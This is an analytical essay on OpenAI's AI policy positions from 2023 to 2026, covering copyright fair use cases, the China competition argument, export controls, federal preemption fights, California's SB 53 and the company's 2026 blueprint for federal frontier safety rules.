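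Bibas's ruling survived an appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported that Ross told the appeals court in March 2026 that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. The judges were not persuaded, and on 29 September Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, described the decision as a warning for OpenAI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). But Ross's tool only retrieved passages from judicial opinions and did not generate text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also noted that the tool competed more directly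 with its source than chatbots do with theirs.

The rulings therefore only partly support Lehane's first premise. Both judges who considered large language models found training transformative, but they disagreed about market harm, which Chhabria considered the more important factor.

### The New York Times case in late 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Stein on 4 September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial. The best evidence in OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) is about "regurgitation", when a model reproduces its training text. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' articles, or about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. An economist hired by OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit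 the publishers' websites any less.

The regurgitation figures are good evidence against the claim that people use ChatGPT to read old Times articles for free, but they do not address Chhabria's concern, because a new article can take readers from an old one without repeating any of its sentences. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports the publishers' calculation that a million news-style articles of 500 words would cost about $6,800 to generate, or less than a cent each. The publishers also cited an estimate that by June 2025 OpenAI was scraping 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website. Much of their traffic evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether they have proved the harm that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not.

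A loss could be expensive. The publishers' experts believe OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of their articles, and the publishers want damages for each article instead of each newspaper issue. The ordinary statutory minimum is $750 per work:

6.3 million articles × $750 ≈ $4.7 billion

Some of the articles may not qualify, but a court can award far more than the minimum. Winning on training would not remove all of the risk either, because the Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of pirating books, the same conduct that led to Anthropic's settlement.

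In early September the government intervened, as Lehane had asked it to eighteen months earlier. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) called training "extraordinarily transformative" and rejected the market dilution theory. It noted that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and that nobody thinks she owed him money for her later books. Chhabria's reply to Alsup applies here too, since Didion could not have written enough books to dilute the market.

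On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, including one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which supported neither side. The foundation thought that training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Stein had not yet ruled when the briefs came in, and Axios expected any trial to take place in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026).

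### The licences OpenAI has bought

Rights holders answer that AI companies can pay for what they use, and they can point to OpenAI's own 2023 deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had partnered with more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, News Corp and Vox Media, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

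The deals give rights holders only limited help in court. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm. If they had, almost any copying would cause harm, because an owner could always say that the user should have paid. Signing a deal also doesn't amount to admitting that training needs a licence. The Justice Department noted that publishers can also sell access to live news and paywalled articles, which a developer might want even if training required no licence.

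The deals are a stronger reply to Lehane's third premise, because they show that OpenAI can reach agreement with large publishers and keep building models. Licensing everything may still not be possible. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but found that individual authors usually held the rights and that no organisation could sell them collectively. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) cited evidence that the cost and logistics of a market for these licences would be prohibitive.

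### Would losing fair use end the race?

Lehane gave no direct evidence that Chinese developers would ignore American copyright, writing only that there was "little doubt" they would. He was probably right. China's 2023 rules on generative AI tell developers to respect intellectual property, but an American novelist would have a hard time enforcing them. Still, the United States does not usually abandon a property right because people in China violate it. In the same submission, Lehane complained that the Chinese Communist Party treated violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and he wanted protection for OpenAI's model weights. He could say these positions were consistent because fair use is not a violation, but then his case depends on training being fair use, and competition with China adds little to it.

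The prediction that America would lose to China is the weakest part of the argument. Chhabria called the suggestion that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". A developer that loses on fair use often has to pay for a licence and can then continue. Anthropic remained one of the leading developers after its settlement, though that payment was for pirated books, not for an annual licence to train on everything.

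Lehane's own account of AI progress also makes the prediction doubtful. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and he counted data among those resources. On that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Losing 10 per cent would cost only a small fraction of that amount:

log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.046

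A developer would lose less than a twentieth of what it gains from a tenfold increase. The estimate is crude because well-edited books and journalism may be worth more than an average web page.

A better version of OpenAI's argument is that copyright covers nearly everything people write online, including forum posts and abandoned blogs whose owners nobody can find. If Stein required permission for all of it, a developer could license the Times but not the billions of other pages, and might have to discard most of its data, which would be a serious disadvantage. Even so, the Justice Department claimed less than Lehane did. It said only that paid licences would "at least hamper innovation" and favour foreign competitors, and took no position on whether licensing was feasible or would threaten the industry's survival.

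National security could still matter in court, because the Supreme Court has let judges consider public benefits under the fourth fair use factor. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, dismisses the national security argument as lobbying "masquerading as national security policy". Chhabria also rejected Meta's claim that making developers pay would harm the public interest. Congress could reasonably consider whether American AI companies deserve a subsidy from authors to compete with China, but Lehane did not ask it to.

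### How China became central to OpenAI's case

China was a minor topic in OpenAI's 2023 proposals. Altman told the Senate that American leadership was important if AI was to reflect democratic values, but he spent far more time on licences and tests.

By 25 July 2024, competition had become Altman's main theme. In a Washington Post article, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, he described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits widely and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to increase their power. He warned that if such governments took the lead, they would force companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their citizens and build "next-generation cyberweapons", according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

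He recommended better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, a commercial diplomacy policy, and new international norms. He mentioned an AI equivalent of an atomic energy agency as only one possible model for those norms, and he still wanted a dialogue with China. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found an "undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

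In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download its weights. Lehane conceded in March that R1 was at best equal to several American models, but treated it as a sign that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and warned that Chinese law could require it to hand over user data. This is a real concern for people who use DeepSeek's own app, but not for a hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own computers, though the hospital might still have to worry about a hidden back door.

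The dialogue with China and the international agency had disappeared. In their place, Lehane proposed to divide the world into three export zones.

### The three export tiers

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and largely barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Lehane wanted to keep these three tiers but move many more countries into the least restricted one.

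| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Allies and others that commit to "democratic AI principles" and are unlikely to pass chips on | No national caps on computing power |
| II | Countries that have failed to stop chips or other American technology reaching Tier III | Stricter controls, with help to reach Tier I |
| III | China, countries aligned with it and others under US arms embargoes | No advanced chips or American AI systems |

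India, for example, faced a cap under the Biden rule but could have joined Tier I under OpenAI's scheme by making the commitment and guarding against smuggling.

Lehane explained the plan in terms that companies often use when pitching to investors. His "total addressable market", meaning everyone who might conceivably buy, was the whole world except China and its few allies. His "serviceable addressable market", the part a company can actually reach, was the countries that preferred "to build AI on democratic rails". American diplomats would try to "maximally expand" the market share of democratic AI in Tier I and coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips.

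The scheme's test for democracy was vague. Countries would qualify for Tier I by using AI in ways that promoted their citizens' freedom, but Lehane did not say who would judge this or what would happen to a government that broke its promise. Tier II was only for countries with a record of leaking technology. An autocracy with no such record and no ties to China would therefore fall into neither lower tier, and a written commitment might be enough to put it in Tier I.

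The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule.

### A threat model and a sales argument

Rivalry with China can be a threat model, and Altman described part of one in a 2024 article. He identified the harm as authoritarian control, exercised through surveillance, seized data and cyberweapons, but didn't say how capable a model would have to be or how large a lead China would need. Those details matter because a government can already spy on its citizens with fairly ordinary AI, and an American lead doesn't prevent that.

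The argument about China is also a commercial one, since OpenAI sells the product that Lehane wanted the world to buy. The same policies usually serve both purposes. More data centres, free training data and larger export markets would help OpenAI whether or not they restrained the Chinese government. The best test of OpenAI's concern about China is whether it supports policies that would reduce the threat but inconvenience the company.

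Security is one such policy. If China stole the weights of a leading American model, it could close the gap overnight, so someone who feared this above all would want the government to compel AI companies to protect their weights. SB 1047 would have done so in California, yet Lehane wanted relief from laws like it. He proposed security requirements for data centres abroad, but only voluntary measures at home. He wrote of controls over model weights with the qualifier "if any", and wanted to balance them against wider sales of American models. The fear of China may well have been sincere, but it did little to make Lehane support rules that would restrict OpenAI.

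### Does slowing American developers raise the risk?

The case against slowing down does not depend on OpenAI's profits. American law can bind American developers but not Chinese ones. If a rule delays the leading American laboratories by a year, the most powerful model may come from a company that no American official can inspect, under a government that wants to use it for repression. If that company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The United States would also lose much of its influence over any international agreement. Keeping the lead would give careful American developers more time to test their models.

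How long a developer can spend on testing depends on the size of its lead. Suppose that three months of testing would cut the chance that a model causes a disaster from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A developer with a six-month lead can run the tests and still be first. With a one-month lead, it would fall behind a rival that skipped them, and the rival would release an untested model with the 10 per cent risk.

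The reply is that racing creates this situation. The developer with a one-month lead and its rival will both be tempted to skip the tests, although they would be safer if both ran them. Speed also does little to protect against a model that its developer cannot control, which would be dangerous whichever country built it. An agreement to test would help, but a government will find it harder to negotiate such an agreement if it describes the contest as one it must win. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to escape human control.

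In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The lead that Lehane feared losing has lasted, but his prediction is untested because no court has yet taken fair use away from OpenAI. A lead of that length leaves room for a safety test that takes several weeks, but perhaps not for a licence that takes a year. That is a reason to give regulators enough staff and computing power to work quickly, but it hardly justifies having no mandatory tests.

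How Chinese developers keep up also matters. That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on distillation, faster American progress also speeds up theirs. Better security and chip controls could preserve the American lead without anyone having to hurry. Amodei also called for mandatory safety testing, so a company can take the Chinese threat seriously and still accept binding rules at home.

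## The 2025 Senate hearing, the state-law moratorium and SB 53

Only Congress could grant the preemption OpenAI had asked for. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a much broader preemption, and the Senate rejected it. California then passed SB 53, the country's first safety law for frontier models. OpenAI had asked the state to count its existing agreements as compliance with any such law, and a year later it wrote that it had supported SB 53.

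### Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025

Two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman testified before its Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", according to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

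"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

Cruz's question was loaded, because he had just said that SB 1047 was "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have set up a kind of motor vehicle department for AI models. Both chambers of California's legislature had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and no developer would have needed the state's approval to release a model. Altman could also say that he was rejecting only a heavy-handed process. But later in the hearing he objected to delay itself. He told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that OpenAI's staff had a running joke about great new products "not available in the EU", because of the "long process before a model can go out" there. The same complaint would apply to the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023, since applying for a licence also takes time.

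Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side wanted European-style approval either, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No. I think some policy is good," Altman said. He added that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". This was the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his mind. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it themselves. The example weakens his argument, since airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it.

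| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A licence for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities | "Disastrous", in the form Cruz described |
| Safety standards | Government sets them and models must pass | Industry works them out first, and government can then adopt them |
| Outside testing | Compulsory independent audits | A critical part of OpenAI's own process, in answer to a question about voluntary evaluations |
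| Federal body | A new agency that could revoke licences | No new agency; standards from NIST "can be helpful" but are not needed |

In 2023 Altman had said that licensing was for when the technology approached AGI, which might be far off. In his written statement for the 2025 hearing, he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. By his 2023 standard, licensing would therefore be due in less than four years, so he is unlikely to have dropped the idea because it was premature. He may have decided that licensing would not work, or that it would let China catch up. The second reason fits the rest of his testimony better, since he told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time".

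Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, contrasted this hearing with the one in 2023 but slightly overstated the lack of references to AI safety. Altman wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe", and when John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity, Altman called for "humility and some caution". But he did not propose any rule to deal with the danger.

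The senators who questioned Altman in 2023 regretted not having regulated social media, while the chairman of the committee that questioned him in 2025 was worried about losing to China. Altman broadly agreed with his questioners both times, so his spoken answers are a poor guide to his private views in either year.

OpenAI was more careful in the written answers it sent the committee afterwards. Schatz asked whether the company still kept the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House in July 2023. OpenAI did not say yes or no, replying only that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use" of AI. Asked the same question about the commitments it made at the Seoul summit in 2024, it said it "remains committed to fulfilling" them. OpenAI also praised its work with the US AI Safety Institute as a good model of voluntary partnership, the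 arrangement it had proposed to the White House in March.

### The ten-year moratorium

In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support "a 10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". He had already told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that a patchwork of state rules would be "quite bad" and that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of them.

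Three days later, House Republicans published their version of the idea, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The House passed it on 22 May as part of Trump's budget bill, which was approved by 215 votes to 214.

Putting the moratorium in a budget bill was convenient because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But every provision in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws does not obviously do so. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws to get part of a new $500 million broadband fund. Opponents feared that the wording would also put $42 billion in older broadband grants at risk.

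Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but she abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the moratorium. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

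The vote margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Even Cruz, who supported the moratorium, voted to remove it, because once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by losing in public. But the vote does show that they could not hold a majority, even in a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass.

The House text was broader than OpenAI's March proposal because it also covered ordinary uses such as automated hiring, and developers would not have had to do anything in exchange, even voluntary testing. In his answer to Cruz, Altman therefore supported the bill's aim but did not commit to the bill itself, which he had not yet seen. In late June, at a live recording of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, he again said that a patchwork of state laws would be a mess, though he still wanted some rules for the riskiest capabilities.

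If the House version had become law, no state could have enforced a frontier safety law until 2035. Altman expected AGI by January 2029. On that timeline, AGI would have existed for more than six years without an enforceable safety law, unless Congress had passed one.

### The letter to Newsom

After the Senate vote, the states could still legislate, and SB 53 was moving through California's legislature. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, did not name the bill. He asked California to consider a frontier developer compliant with its requirements if the developer did either of two things:

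- signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice;
- entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and Lehane said it was the first American AI company to do so. It already had an agreement with CAISI, so it would have met both conditions before California's law existed.

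The letter sensibly suggests that a developer that has written a thorough safety framework for the EU should not have to write a different one for California. States often accept each other's inspections and qualifications. But Lehane wanted California to accept a developer's signature without checking whether the developer then kept its commitments. Under his proposal, a company that made an agreement with CAISI in January and stopped sharing its models in March would arguably still have met the state's requirements.

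The European route was stronger than the voluntary agreement with CAISI because only the European code rests on a law backed by fines. But European officials enforce that law for the benefit of Europeans. They also receive most of the safety documents privately, while SB 53 would have made developers publish theirs.

Lehane argued that federal and European bodies could carry out tests "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need classified information. This is true, but SB 53 required developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It did not require California to test models, and none of the developers' duties required access to classified information.

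He also warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which many people blame for the state's housing shortage. OpenAI (2025) repeated the comparison when it published the letter on 12 August, and said that large firms can absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". But SB 53's main duties already applied only to large firms, those with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

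### SB 53 as signed

Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes SB 53 as a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. SB 53 builds on the report by the experts Newsom convened after he vetoed the earlier bill. It keeps that bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for defining a frontier model, but it relies on disclosure and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

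A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risks include help with making biological weapons, serious cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and models that evade their developer's control. The developer must also describe how it protects its model weights from theft.

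Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 also protects employees who report risks and provides for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, for research and safety testing.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) treats SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence. If every large developer must disclose how it tests for biological weapons risk, for example, officials and rivals can compare the methods, and a later law can require the best of them.

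Legislators weakened the bill in its last weeks. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, though they would still send the state confidential summaries. The bill also lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computing power could have faced a first penalty of $20 million.

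The final text reflects a small part of Lehane's proposal. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to meet the state's incident-reporting rules.

| Question | Lehane's letter | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Which outside rules count? | The EU code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Federal rules or guidance that the state designates |
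| Which state duties do they replace? | All state requirements for frontier developers | Incident reporting only |
| How strict must they be? | No minimum | At least equivalent to California's |
| What if a developer breaks them? | The letter does not say | The developer has broken California's law |

SB 53 handles duplication well. If the federal government adopts an equivalent reporting rule, developers can file one report. Otherwise, California's rule stays in force. OpenAI got much less than it had asked for, because it must still publish a framework even though it signed the European code and has an agreement with CAISI.

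The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In his announcement, he said the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact a comprehensive AI policy (Governor of California, 2025).

### Did OpenAI support the bill?

In his September 2026 post on the AI policy window, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". But the press article *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had lobbied against the legislation, and another, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), called it the law that OpenAI "once fought".

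Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 in 2025 also conflict. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed OpenAI among the opponents, alongside the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cited a Politico report that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. The Assembly committee's summary of positions that September named two groups that opposed the bill and three that opposed it unless amended, but did not include OpenAI in either category.

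In October 2025, Kwon wrote on X that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only provided comments on harmonising it with other standards. OpenAI's letter to Newsom fits that description if "harmonising" can include exempting the company from the state's requirements. If legislators had accepted the letter's proposal in full, SB 53 would have imposed no duties on OpenAI that California could enforce.

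OpenAI preferred federal rules and did not endorse SB 53, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased to see" a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

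OpenAI gave SB 53 real support only after it had passed. In July 2026, Lehane praised California for having "established the core disclosure framework", and in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. His September sentence is therefore true only of the period after passage, and it is misleading as a description of OpenAI's position while the bill was being debated. OpenAI lobbied to replace the bill's requirements with commitments it had already made, though "fought" is too strong if it suggests a public campaign like the one against SB 1047. Lehane admitted in the September post that OpenAI had not endorsed some bills in the past, but he was referring to four other California bills.

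### The subpoenas

Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, was one of SB 53's three sponsors. On 10 October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August, while he and his wife were having dinner, to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena sought Encode's communications about SB 53 and information about Elon Musk. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while the bill was pending.

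Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued to stop the company's restructuring, and OpenAI had countersued. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction. Kwon replied to Calvin that a group that enters a lawsuit should expect questions, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He said the subpoena was routine and had nothing to do with opposing regulation, and that deputies often serve legal papers part-time.

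Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk, because Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and a defendant may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for outside support. It accounts less well for the questions about SB 53, because a bill on safety disclosures had little to do with whether OpenAI could change its corporate structure. Kwon said the company was asking who had funded Encode's work on the lawsuit and the bill, and Calvin said Musk had not funded either.

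OpenAI also sent subpoenas to groups that had filed nothing in the case. One was the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had spoken to about the restructuring. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

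A nonprofit with three employees had to find lawyers and answer questions about its lobbying during the last weeks of the legislative session. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to influence the vote on SB 53.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, two weeks after the Newsom letter, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The network's main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It supported a single national policy on AI and opposed what it saw as excessive state regulation.

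Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had spent heavily in the 2024 elections, often on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Lehane had helped build Fairshake and was reportedly involved in setting up Leading the Future too.

The Brockmans gave the new group $25 million in 2025, and the group said it had raised $125 million in total by the end of the year. That November, an affiliated advocacy group announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law.

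Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member running for Congress. Bores had written the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. By early 2026 an affiliate had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him, some of which attacked his past work for the data company Palantir instead of his views on AI. The network also backed congressional candidates in Texas and Illinois. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI regulation.

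OpenAI has said that it does not fund Leading the Future, and it treats the Brockmans' donations as personal. That is legally correct, and a company cannot easily stop its president from spending his own money. But Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 essay on superintelligence and helps run the company, so state legislators can't be expected to ignore his money when OpenAI's lobbyists visit them. Legislators considering sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act could also see what had happened to Bores.

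In the post in which he claimed to have supported SB 53, Lehane also listed the RAISE Act as a law that OpenAI had supported, although OpenAI's president had separately paid for a campaign against the man who wrote it.

In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) reported in September that super PACs backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were still spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules. She thought this was consistent with OpenAI praising state laws while calling for federal ones, because the industry would help write the rules in either case. That explanation may be too simple, because Andreessen Horowitz has its own interests, including stakes in many startups that would never come under a frontier safety law, and OpenAI does not control how the firm spends its money.

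### The December 2025 executive order

On 21 November 2025, while Republican leaders were considering putting a moratorium in the annual defence bill, the California Attorney General (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about preemption. The Attorney General stressed that AI companies had to obey the state's consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws like any other business.

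After that attempt failed too, Trump signed his order on 11 December. It called for the Justice Department's litigation task force and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money, a form of pressure Cruz had also tried in June. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

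The order named Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but not SB 53. However, it told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements. A court might well uphold the law, since companies in many other industries have to publish facts about their products. The threat of a lawsuit could still discourage other states from copying it.

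For OpenAI, the most useful part of the order was its instruction to two presidential advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a bill for Congress to preempt state AI rules. The Action Plan had left this out in July. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, roughly the subjects OpenAI was willing to leave to the states. It did not have to exempt laws on frontier safety, and the order did not specify what federal duties should replace them.

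Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the RAISE Act later that month. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump's order, and OpenAI had to comply with it.

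## The 2026 proposals for mandatory federal rules without a licence

By the spring of 2026 Congress had still not preempted state AI laws. California and New York had passed safety laws for frontier models, and Illinois was about to. OpenAI changed its approach and encouraged states to pass similar laws. In June it asked Congress to turn those state laws into a mandatory national framework that would replace them. Over the following months it accepted more and more duties, but did not return to the licence Altman had proposed in 2023.

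### Reverse federalism

Shortly before the Illinois legislature's session ended on 31 May, Lehane described the plan, which he called reverse federalism, in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He thought California and New York would have regulated AI whatever OpenAI did, so the company could only influence "what kind" of rules they adopted.

Lehane's model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured near-identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI, by contrast, was asking for relatively strong rules. Politico found that the AI laws he favoured were generally more permissive than safety advocates wanted and created little new liability for catastrophic harm.

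Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico that the company had worked to weaken California's SB 53 and had watered down New York's RAISE Act by pressing Governor Hochul to bring it close to the California law. He was surprised when OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires developers to hire outside auditors, because he had expected it to ask for a copy of the other two laws, without audits. OpenAI could easily have argued that audits would spoil the uniformity it wanted, so its support for them is good evidence that its position had changed by May, two months before it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

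In July, Lehane said the state laws should all include a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these elements and against "mission creep", by which he meant states managing national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews. Under this division, Illinois could require a developer to explain how it tests for biological weapons risk, but the state should not run the test itself or reject the result.

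### The blueprint of 2 June

OpenAI's blueprint asked Congress to build on the laws of all three states. At a minimum, OpenAI wanted frontier developers to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment and loss of control, and reduce those risks;
- publish a safety framework and reports on how they apply it;
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large;
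- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who report dangers;
- face enforceable consequences if they break the rules.

The evaluations would also cover progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up or carries out the development of more capable AI. OpenAI saw early signs of this in existing systems and thought it might become the decade's most important frontier safety issue.

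The blueprint proposed that Congress preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". States would keep authority over subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. Pairing preemption with federal rules largely answers the main objection to OpenAI's March 2025 request, which would have removed state duties without replacing them with federal ones. OpenAI had also asked for liability protections in 2025, but the blueprint reversed that position and rejected "blanket safe harbors" for companies whose models cause severe harm.

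Zvi Mowshowitz had dismissed the January 2025 plan as an optional safe harbor. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that the new document "exceeds expectations a lot", though much would depend on how Congress implemented it.

Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan released their House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the rules.

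Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected that the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". His objection also applies to OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI called the three state laws a foundation and not an endpoint, but after preemption only Congress could build on them, and Congress had taken years just to produce a draft. The House bill, unlike the blueprint, partly addresses this problem with a three-year limit, after which the states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the preemption.

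### An evaluator without a veto

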